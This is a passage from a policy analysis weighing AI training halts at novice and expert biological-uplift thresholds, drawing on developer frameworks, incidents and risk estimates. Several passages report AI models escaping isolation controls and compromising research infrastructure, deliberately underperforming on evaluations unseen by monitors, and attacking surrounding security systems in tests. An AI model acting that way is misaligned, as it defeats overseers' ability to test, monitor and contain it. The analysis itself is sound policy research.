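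Critics of a halt can reasonably reply that the safeguards have worked so far. Even Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming, concedes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that for today's systems "safeguards do solve most of the problems". The safeguards don't have to be perfect, either. If they stopped nine of the ten would-be attackers in the earlier example from getting help, the expected number of extra attacks would fall from 0.4 to 0.04.

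But safeguards can fail for everyone at once. Suppose classifiers let through 1% of novices' harmful requests in an ordinary year, and each year has a 5% chance of a failure that removes the protection altogether. On average, about 6% of harmful requests get through, and more than four fifths of that comes from the rare total failure. Halving the ordinary leak would lower the average only to about 5.5%, while halving the chance of total failure would lower it to about 3.5%. Jailbreak tests mostly measure the ordinary leak. The contractor gap was a partial failure of the rarer kind, and Anthropic took eleven months to find it.

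So the premise about safeguards is believable, though they probably stop most novices most of the time. The premise also creates a difficulty for the rest of the argument, because both incidents involved models that Anthropic had already trained, and a training halt would have prevented neither.

### A pause in release and a pause in training

Anthropic's recent decisions help distinguish problems that call for holding back a finished model from problems that call for not training the next one. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. The company had held back three things, for different reasons.

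| What Anthropic held back | Reason Amodei gave |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks, until January | Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment |

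Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the release was paused because the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" more capable models require. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation of the training delay, which does not mention classifiers. He added that no incident, or credible fear of one, caused the training delay.

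The division makes sense. Delaying a release keeps customers from misusing a model and costs the company only sales, but it doesn't prevent theft. The main danger of novice uplift is misuse by customers. By Anthropic's own practice, then, weak biology filters are a reason to delay a release, but a reason to delay training only when the company can't protect the finished model from theft.

Amodei would write something similar into law. Johnson reports that Amodei sees two ways to slow development: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, and blocking the training and deployment of new models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and favours caps on computing power. Lifland supports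 giving governments the power to block training, but expects disputes about when to use it. Biological tests would cause many such disputes, since companies and outside reviewers already disagree about what the results mean.

### A halt does not recall released models

The most damaging objection to the argument is that novice uplift is already available. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have been selling models that they treat as past the novice threshold. A training halt would leave those models running, with the same filters and the same gaps. The misuse attempts that Anthropic has caught are consistent with this objection. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all less capable than Fable and Mythos.

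Other countries' models make the objection stronger. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At that lag, models about as capable as the ones that first prompted precautions in May 2025 would have appeared in China by May 2026 at the latest. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can patch, monitor or withdraw the copies.

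The objection would be much weaker if testing had shown that the model crossed the threshold and the developer had then not released it. That is no longer possible for the first model to cross the novice threshold, but it is still possible for every later one.

Defenders of a halt can reply that the next model may add more risk than the last. Suppose a released model raises novices' chance of success from 2% to 6%, and its successor would raise it to 12%. A halt leaves the existing gain of 4 points but prevents a further 6. If the successor would raise the chance only to 7%, a halt prevents just 1 point, and the same effort would do more good if it went to safeguards for existing models. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but because errors compound over a long project, there is reason to expect some sudden jumps in novices' success rates.

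A halt would give governments and developers time to strengthen their defences. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Time is more useful against known agents than novel ones, because governments already know what to stock and detect. They could use a halt to fill vaccine reserves and require suppliers and contract laboratories to check their customers. Developers could use it to find out whether their classifiers are running everywhere they should be.

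How much a halt slows AI progress depends on what it covers. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's six-week delay, during which the company's research continues, and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most of the 42 days are offset because researchers keep finding better methods and can use them in the training run when it starts. The group estimates that Anthropic's new rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones would have a larger effect if the company kept to it as progress speeds up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

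The halt defined in this report would be broader than Anthropic's delay, because it would also stop the later stages of training that improve existing models. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might spend the six weeks on those stages, using models that had already finished pretraining. There is no evidence that it did, but an agreement that banned only pretraining would permit this and might therefore achieve very little.

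**A halt leaves less to steal or copy.** Weights that are never trained can't be stolen, and this is the most dependable benefit of a halt because it doesn't rest on any estimate of how well the filters work. In 2025 Anthropic decided that its security at the novice threshold need not stop insiders, and protecting the weights was one of Amodei's main reasons for delaying pretraining. A halt also limits distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it warns that the resulting models could reach the public without its safeguards. During a halt, rivals could still catch up to today's level, but they would have no stronger model to copy.

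This benefit depends on wide participation. If American companies stopped training and Chinese companies did not, Chinese models would pass today's American models in roughly 6 to 12 months, based on Amodei's estimate of the gap, and some of them would be free to download.

### What a halt would cost

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

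Delaying AI's benefits would be a serious harm because many of them are medical. Each year of a halt would postpone some treatments, and people would die waiting for them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei cites this as one reason he feels progress is urgent. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong drug candidates.

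Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a one-year halt delays treatments that would have saved 100,000 people, and that the feared attack would kill 10 million. To break even, the halt must lower the chance of that attack by one percentage point. Mowshowitz endorses an estimate that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 amounts to hundreds of billions of dollars in expected harm, so a reduction of even a tenth of a point would be worth tens of billions a year. But a full point is a lot to expect from a measure that leaves existing models in use, and the companies' tests cannot show that novice uplift has raised the risk by that much.

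Supporters of a halt can fairly answer that safeguards also hold back medicine. Most professional biologists can't get Fable 5's help with their research until vetted access expands. A halt would leave today's models available, and developers could spend the time getting them to the researchers who are now blocked. Some of the treatments people expect from the next model might come from fuller use of the current one.

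How much a company loses by halting also depends on who else stops. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei described the six-week delay as very substantial in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks alone, but keeps its lead if everyone waits. The same is true of states, which is why Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research early, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

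That answers the objection that a halt is infeasible better than it answers the question of how the halt would end. A novice threshold is a poor test for ending a halt because models that have crossed it don't fall back below it. Anthropic's delay is a better pattern. It runs until January, and Amodei has said that he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. States could likewise tie the end of a halt to the strength of the defences rather than to the model's abilities. Without such a rule, the losses from a halt have no upper limit, and the premise that they are acceptable cannot be defended.

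### When novice uplift would justify a halt

If novices gain a great deal from a model but the developer can protect its weights, the right response is to hold back the release, tighten the filters and vet the users. A halt becomes the better response only under narrower conditions, all of which would have to be met.

Novice uplift would have to be large and still growing to justify a training halt. Evaluators would need to run trials in which people use models with their refusals removed, and be unable to rule out a large rise in novices' success at the stages that matter for agents that spread from person to person. They would also need a reason to expect the next generation of models to add much more uplift, such as a steep rise between the last two generations. A precautionary rating for a single model does not meet this condition.

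For novice uplift to justify a training halt, withholding the model from release would have to be insufficient. It would be insufficient if outside reviewers found that the developer could not protect its weights from a capable thief or its own insiders, or if another developer was about to publish the weights of a comparable model. Coverage failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms count only if they keep recurring after companies have looked for them, because companies can fix the others.

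The halt would have to include every developer close to the same ability, which today means developers in at least the United States and China. It would have to cover the later stages of training as well as pretraining, and probably some of the research in between. Otherwise, each month of the halt could delay that ability by only days.

Governments would also have to know what they were waiting for. A halt that lasts until several countries have built up vaccine stocks against listed agents, or until developers reach a stated level of weight security, has a purpose that outsiders can check and a defined end. If the only plan is to wait for models to become less dangerous in the hands of novices, further safeguards are the better choice, because they can begin at once and apply to models already in use.

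## The case for a training halt at expert uplift

OpenAI has already written a halt at expert uplift into its own rules. When a model crosses the novice threshold, OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. When a model crosses the expert threshold, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

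On a literal reading, the clause would let OpenAI end the halt by writing a standard before it had built anything that met it. The framework closes most of that gap by also requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is being developed. But OpenAI judges its own compliance. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards, at Critical as well as at High, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. A reckless competitor's release could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its protections at the one level where it promises to stop.

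### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards sounded firmer than OpenAI's clause. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, points out that it had an escape clause from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to act.

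In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise, mainly because it feared falling behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund describe a second reason. If crossing a threshold triggers very costly protections or a pause, a company has a motive not to declare that its model has crossed it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think it was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not have honoured. They still saw a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious. They doubt that a published report admitting high risk would have the same effect.

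| | What the developer does at the expert threshold | Does training stop? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Specifies and applies Critical-level safeguards | Yes, until it has specified them |
| Anthropic, acting alone | Extends protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses, and advises policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats | Not required |
| Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry | Makes a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or stealing it | Not stated |

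Anthropic still promises to delay development when it has a clear lead, and when all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", which it defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that crossed CB-2 but not that research threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but other states could not rely on that.

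The argument for turning OpenAI's clause into an international rule rests on five claims. A novel agent could do far more harm than a known one. A model that helps experts make one is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company. Filters offer less protection against experts than against novices, because a specialist's harmful request looks like ordinary research. Evaluators could detect when a model crosses the threshold early enough to act, and stopping training would contain the danger. The claims about harm, theft and filters explain why milder responses might fail. The case for a halt also depends on the claims about detection and containment, and the evidence for those is weaker.

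### How much worse a novel agent could be

Both companies tie the expert threshold to harm on the scale of a pandemic. The more people an attack would kill, the less a halt has to reduce its probability to break even. In the earlier illustration, a one-year halt broke even with a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. If the attack would kill 100 million, a reduction of a tenth of a point is enough.

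Nobody can measure a tenth of a point, though, and anyone can justify almost any sacrifice by assuming a large enough death toll. Known agents are also closer to novel ones in potential deaths than they appear, since an outbreak as deadly as the 1918 influenza would kill more than 150 million people today. The difference is that no defence has been prepared against a novel agent.

The worst case is therefore probably worse for novel agents than for known ones, but the typical case may not be. A team that designs a new agent can't know how it will behave in people, and its first attempts will probably fail or spread poorly, whereas known agents have a documented record of harm. The claim about severity is sound if it refers to the worst case, and this is enough to justify more caution at the expert threshold than at the novice threshold.

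### Danger before release

At the novice threshold, Anthropic saw little added risk from insiders, because the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Insiders matter more at the expert threshold, because only a few groups could use a model to make a novel agent, and a single stolen copy in the hands of one of them could account for most of the risk. OpenAI similarly writes in its framework that its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, as well as a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

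The protections that companies have promised do not match this danger. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's fourth security level for the whole industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level attackers. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, claims that standards like the fifth level aren't currently possible. A model past the expert threshold could therefore have protections that its own developer considers too weak. This is the best reason for a halt, because no change to the product's filters would help.

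An international agreement might reduce the security that developers need. Anthropic writes that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible governance regime. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, developers would mainly have to guard against everyone else. This reasoning seems optimistic, since states routinely spy on their treaty partners.

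The biological case for acting before release rests mostly on theft and insiders, because a model's own actions during development, though a real danger, matter less in biology. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) that the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model that broke out in the same way could not make a biological agent without people or automated equipment to do the physical work.

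### Telling scientists from attackers

Filters aimed at novices block few legitimate users because most people have no reason to ask detailed questions about dangerous biology, but specialists ask such questions every day. Suppose 100,000 specialists use a model for their research and 10 of them intend harm. A check that caught 90% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest scientists would flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 honest scientists. Reviewers would have to clear more than 100 honest scientists for each attacker they found, and one attacker would keep full access.

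A company can avoid this problem by blocking whole subjects for everyone, as Anthropic has done with virology in Fable 5. The model then loses much of its value to biologists but remains useful for programming, teaching and nearly everything else. Safeguards therefore block more legitimate use at the expert threshold, but they won't necessarily fail there. Taken alone, the difficulty of filtering is a reason to restrict biology to vetted users, or block it for everyone, before stopping training.

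If a company blocks virology for its customers, expert uplift adds to the case for a halt only in combination with theft or insiders. The full model is still on the company's servers, where it could be stolen, and researchers who test versions without refusals have the kind of access that the company has decided is too dangerous to sell.

### Whether evaluators would notice in time

A halt works best if evaluators detect the threshold crossing before training ends. If they detect it afterwards, the dangerous model already exists, and the company has to guard it or delete it. OpenAI's framework mostly calls for tests before deployment. The company tests a model partway through its development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.

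Developers can misjudge that risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. Staffing changes can also weaken detection. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Other governments had no way to check who was right, which is a problem for any agreement whose trigger depends on one company's evaluators.

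Models may also become harder to test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in those tests, and otherwise found it more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. But a halt rule depends on test scores, so it could fail if a model hid an ability even occasionally. The framework recommends using a conservative upper bound on a model's score in such cases, which would cause more false alarms.

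Biology adds its own delay because trials with experts take weeks and evidence that a model has crossed the threshold usually looks incomplete, since nobody can ethically test the whole path to a weapon. The motive that worried Anthropic also applies here. A training halt is the most severe consequence a threshold can have, so it gives a company the strongest reason to find that its model falls just short. A government whose leading company would have to stop has a similar reason.

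Two recent proposals would help. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see results during training and would have less reason than the company to play them down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to justify continuing, instead of training by default until a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as their equivalents in aviation or nuclear power.

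An agreement could also halt training when evaluators expect the next stage to cross the threshold. OpenAI's framework already calls for "extreme caution" with models that have reached Critical or that the company expects to reach it. Halting on a forecast would leave fewer dangerous weights to protect, but it would also stop some runs that would never have crossed the threshold, and developers would dispute the forecasts.

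### What a halt would leave running

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has judged any model it has released to be past the expert threshold. A halt could therefore come before the public has access to such a model, which is no longer possible at the novice threshold. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the expert threshold in June, so there may not be much time left.

The expert threshold is aimed mainly at teams without a leading specialist, including private groups and smaller state programmes. Some object that capable states need little help from AI, which is true. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a vast secret weapons programme into the early 1990s. A government with thousands of trained scientists can recruit its own specialists, and a halt would not disarm it.

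The objection applies least to a model that proposes something no specialist had thought of, because that would help even the strongest programme. It is also useful to negotiators, because if the leading states would gain little militarily from biological uplift, they would give up little military advantage from it by agreeing to a halt. The main obstacle is that they would also give up everything else the next model could do.

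Specialised biology models are a harder problem. Models like Evo, which designed working viruses that infect bacteria, need far less computing power than the largest general models, so a cap on computing power could miss them. The experts whom this threshold concerns are also the people best able to use them. Developers of general models build specialised ones too. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-science model that the company put through the same four design tests as Astra, and it lists trust-based access among the safeguards. Existing general models can also help build new specialised ones. Astra did well at this in SecureBio's tests, so scientists could keep improving these tools throughout a halt.

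Such tools mostly make predictions or propose designs. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 largely because it lacked original ideas and sound judgment, which a team without a leading specialist would need. Advances in general models are more likely to provide these abilities than advances in such tools. A halt would therefore slow the replacement of leading specialists more than it would slow progress in their software. It would slow teams that already have such a specialist much less.

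States could close part of this gap with a separate rule on training data. The developers of Evo voluntarily left out viruses that infect people, and an agreement could require developers to get permission before including them. This would burden vaccine researchers, and inspectors would find it much harder to watch many small laboratories than a few large data centres.

### The Astra cybersecurity pause

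OpenAI's framework has the same halt clause for cybersecurity and biology, and the company first had to apply it in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risk.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet new security rules |
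| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and reported that many Astra workloads and its largest planned run were still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with new safeguards |

OpenAI responded quickly. Evaluators had seen the worrying results over a few days, the company reached its conclusion on the night of August 6, and it told the public the next day. Axios reported that it also voluntarily informed the US government. OpenAI accepted several weeks of delay and gave up computing power to its new monitoring.

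But it is not a clean test of the halt clause. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. In response to the suspected crossing, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. By August 18 some Astra training and evaluations met them, and OpenAI was running smaller-scale training to check how models behaved before it resumed the large run. The company treated "halt further development" as an instruction to move development into safer conditions. The wording allows that because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced new controls on the same day as its finding.

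OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on August 18 and released Astra 16 days later under the old text. Readers have to piece together the requirements of the Critical standard for cybersecurity from several posts and a system card. OpenAI itself decided to restart training and release the model, although it had said that it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing.

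The release came 27 days after the first warning. Supporters of the clause can point out that the company built better protections in that time. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Critics can reply that a clause permitting release within a month is hardly a halt.

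### What carries over to biology

Isolated test environments, encrypted weights and closer monitoring of staff and models protect a biologically dangerous model as much as one that is good at cyberattacks. Theft and insiders are the main dangers before a biologically dangerous model is released, so these are the measures a biological halt would most need to produce. The August response also showed that a company can act on the rule-out standard within a day if it is willing to.

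Direct tests of Astra's cyberattacks turned a suspicion on August 7 into a firm finding by September 1, but a similar suspicion in biology might never be confirmed. A halt under the same clause could then go on for a long time without a finding, or end because the company was tired of waiting for one.

Monitoring can also catch less of a biological attack than of a cyberattack. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That suits a model attacking a network, because the attack happens on computers the company can watch. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological agent can take the answers to a laboratory and work for months where the company can't see them.

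Defenders can also repair software. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in a program, and OpenAI began reporting them to its maintainers. The company also gave a small group of testers early access to the model's advanced cyber skills so that they could strengthen defences. Nobody can give people immunity to a novel biological agent in a few weeks. Early access would help vaccine researchers, but they can't make a vaccine against a particular novel agent until they know what the agent is. A refusal rate of 91.5%, even with further filters behind it, is easier to accept when defenders can reverse much of the damage from a failure.

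These differences determine how long a biological halt would last. A halt meant to secure the weights and screen users might need only a few months, but one meant to make countries able to contain an unfamiliar pathogen would take years. OpenAI's framework asks the company to contribute to pandemic preparedness when a model reaches Critical in biology, but the halt doesn't depend on progress in preparedness. Under the present wording, a biological halt could therefore end as quickly as the one in August, with hospitals and health agencies no better prepared.

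### SecureBio's warning about an improvised response

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how, earlier in 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack skills, to selected companies and government agencies so they could find and fix weaknesses. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

The public release of Fable 5 two months later went worse. US officials raised concerns through informal channels that users would get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions but kept the right to bring them back.

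SecureBio argues that a model with dangerous biological abilities could provoke the same kind of scramble, with more at stake. Cybersecurity experts had warned for years about the milestones a model would pass on the way to real attacks. Biology has no agreed milestones, and SecureBio expects the danger to grow along a spectrum of uplift with no single clear line. Officials could therefore be unsure what counts as a dangerous ability and unprepared when one appears.

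To prepare, SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys, and to offer liability protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems testers find. It also wants standard tests, so that scores are comparable across models, and a national rule that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. Virginia has taken a small step in this direction by ordering a study of independent bodies that would check AI systems voluntarily submitted to them.

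SecureBio tests models and would benefit from a requirement to use outside testers, but its account of the Fable episode supports its main point. A 90-minute deadline left no time to examine evidence, and restricting a model by nationality led to an outage for everyone. An order like that would work even worse as the start of an international halt. Other governments would have no way to tell a real biological alarm from an attempt to keep a valuable technology at home, and would have little reason to stop their own developers.

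SecureBio acknowledges that better tests would not settle everything. Governments would still have to decide who may declare that a model has crossed the threshold and what must follow. An agreement would need to name the body that can order a halt and specify the evidence it must share with the other members. It would also need to specify what a developer does with the weights in the first hours, who keeps access to them, and which conditions would let training resume.

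## Comparing the two triggers by expected harm, timing and checkability

The arguments for a halt at each threshold depend on the same few quantities, so one formula can put both on a single scale:

*expected yearly deaths = added capable actors × yearly chance that each attempts an attack × chance of success × deaths per success*

Added capable actors are the people or teams who could carry out an attack with the model's help but not without it. All figures in this table are illustrative.

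| | Novice threshold | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Added capable actors | 10,000 people | 500 teams |
| Yearly chance that each attempts an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per success | 50,000 | 20 million |
| **Expected yearly deaths** | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share of the harm that safeguards prevent | 95% | 50% |
| **Expected yearly deaths with safeguards** | 25 | 5,000 |

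In this example, novices succeed about once a century and expert teams about once in 2,000 years. Expert teams still cause 20 times as many expected deaths, because each of their successes kills 400 times as many people. Safeguards raise that ratio from 20 to 200 because they work better against novices.

### Which assumptions reverse the order

Each row below changes one figure, keeps the others, and gives the value at which the two cases would be equally bad.

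| Assumption | Value in the example | Tie without safeguards | Tie with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per successful novice attack | 50,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Novices who gain the ability | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Deaths per successful expert attack | 20 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Expert teams' chance of success | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The order is most likely to reverse if novices use a known agent that spreads widely. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) puts the typical toll of an epidemic started by an attacker with a known virus at 2.5 million deaths, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 10 million. At 2.5 million deaths per success, novices cause 25,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards, well above the expert case. With safeguards, the figure falls to 1,250, a quarter of the expert figure. The order therefore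 depends on whether safeguards prevent more than 80% of the harm from novices, and they prevent almost none of it when a developer publishes a model's weights.

The example gives novices and expert teams the same attempt rate, though nobody knows either rate. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes adversaries' intentions as poorly understood and leaves open whether they are "secrets or mysteries". Intelligence agencies might uncover a secret, but they cannot discover an intention that nobody has formed yet.

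*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes the five misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Enhancement falls under expert uplift, so these cases are a small hint that specialists may be no less likely than novices to seek this kind of help. But asking for help with research is not the same as attempting an attack, and five cases are too few to support an estimate.

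The formula also treats its terms as independent, but they probably aren't, because an easier project may tempt more people. When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates who could make a virus to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000.

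### Published estimates of the risk

Righetti's model has six terms and covers only lone attackers and very small groups.

| Righetti's scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Yearly deaths | Plausible range of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 | 146–35,000 |
| AI helps people make known viruses and plan attacks | 1.05% | 14,000 | 1,000–305,000 |
| AI or other tools also help discover novel viruses | 1.3% | 52,000 | 4,000–985,000 |

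The middle scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. Together with smaller gains in other groups, that adds about 890,000 capable people, nearly 90 times the number in the worked example. But Righetti expects only 0.02 to 0.3 attempts a year per million capable people, while the worked example assumes 10. These differences happen to cancel, so both calculations give a yearly chance of roughly 1%.

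Novelty hardly changes Righetti's estimated chance of an epidemic, but it raises the typical toll from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. Righetti's yearly death figures appear to be medians of simulated results, not averages. Multiplying the chance of an epidemic by the typical toll gives higher figures, about 26,000 deaths a year for known viruses and 130,000 for novel ones. A government that cares about average harm should probably use these.

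Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the middle scenario was 8,000 deaths a year. The six specialists alone gave 7,000 for known viruses and 68,000 once AI could also help find novel ones, a larger gap than Righetti estimated. The attackers in both scenarios work alone or nearly so, so the last row is closer to novices with novel agents than to the well-funded teams in Anthropic's CB-2, and none of these estimates covers the expert threshold.

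These figures don't show that a halt would do more good than harm. In the earlier illustration, a one-year halt causes 100,000 deaths by delaying treatments. That is ten times the figure for the expert case without safeguards. It also falls within Righetti's range for novel viruses, so someone who accepts the top of that range would favour a halt, but someone who accepts the middle would not. Righetti concluded that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction" and recommended targeted safeguards.

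Two surveys asked more people about a broader event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 experts and superforecasters a similar question, before and after they learned the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

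| Survey | Condition | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 0.3% |
| 2025 | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| 2025 | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| 2025 | The same, but AI companies block jailbreaks and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |
| Follow-up | After the laboratory trial | 0.2% |
| Follow-up | A later trial finds that models raise novices' success fivefold | 0.7% |

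In the 2025 survey, safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added, or about 90%. That is close to the 95% in the worked example, but part of the reduction comes from screening by DNA suppliers, which AI companies do not control. Governments could require that screening without halting any training.

The condition behind the 1.5% figure had already been met. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, although most of the forecasters surveyed had not expected any model to do so until after 2030. In the follow-up, the median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with chatbots would complete the main laboratory tasks and the median superforecaster predicted 16%, but only 5.2% did. So the experts underestimated how soon models would score well and overestimated how much models with those scores would help novices. A trigger based on the experts' 2025 interpretation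 of a test score would have fired too early, at least for the models of that year.

Other surveys give much higher numbers for looser definitions. In late 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a high-consequence event before 2030, a little under 2% a year, but the question included epidemics among animals and plants. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from weapons and cyberattacks combined above 10%, even with practical mitigations. Negotiators would have to agree on which event they mean before they could use any of these percentages.

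### When each trigger would fire

A novice trigger under the rule-out standard would have fired in May 2025. The expert trigger is harder to date. One public forecast, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, gave a median date for each combination of attacker and agent.

| Whom the model helps, and with what | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, known agents | Already reached | OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat |
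| Novices, known agents | Late 2025 | Companies treat it as reached, but nobody has confirmed it |
| Experts, novel agents | Late 2026 | Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the line in June, but no company has declared a crossing |
| Novices, novel agents | Early 2028 | No company has reported it |

The forecast has held up well so far, partly because two of its four dates have arrived or passed without a finding that would settle whether they were right. A treaty body would face the same problem. The forecaster based the expert date mainly on the growing length of the software tasks that models could finish, and admitted that this was a weak guide to biology.

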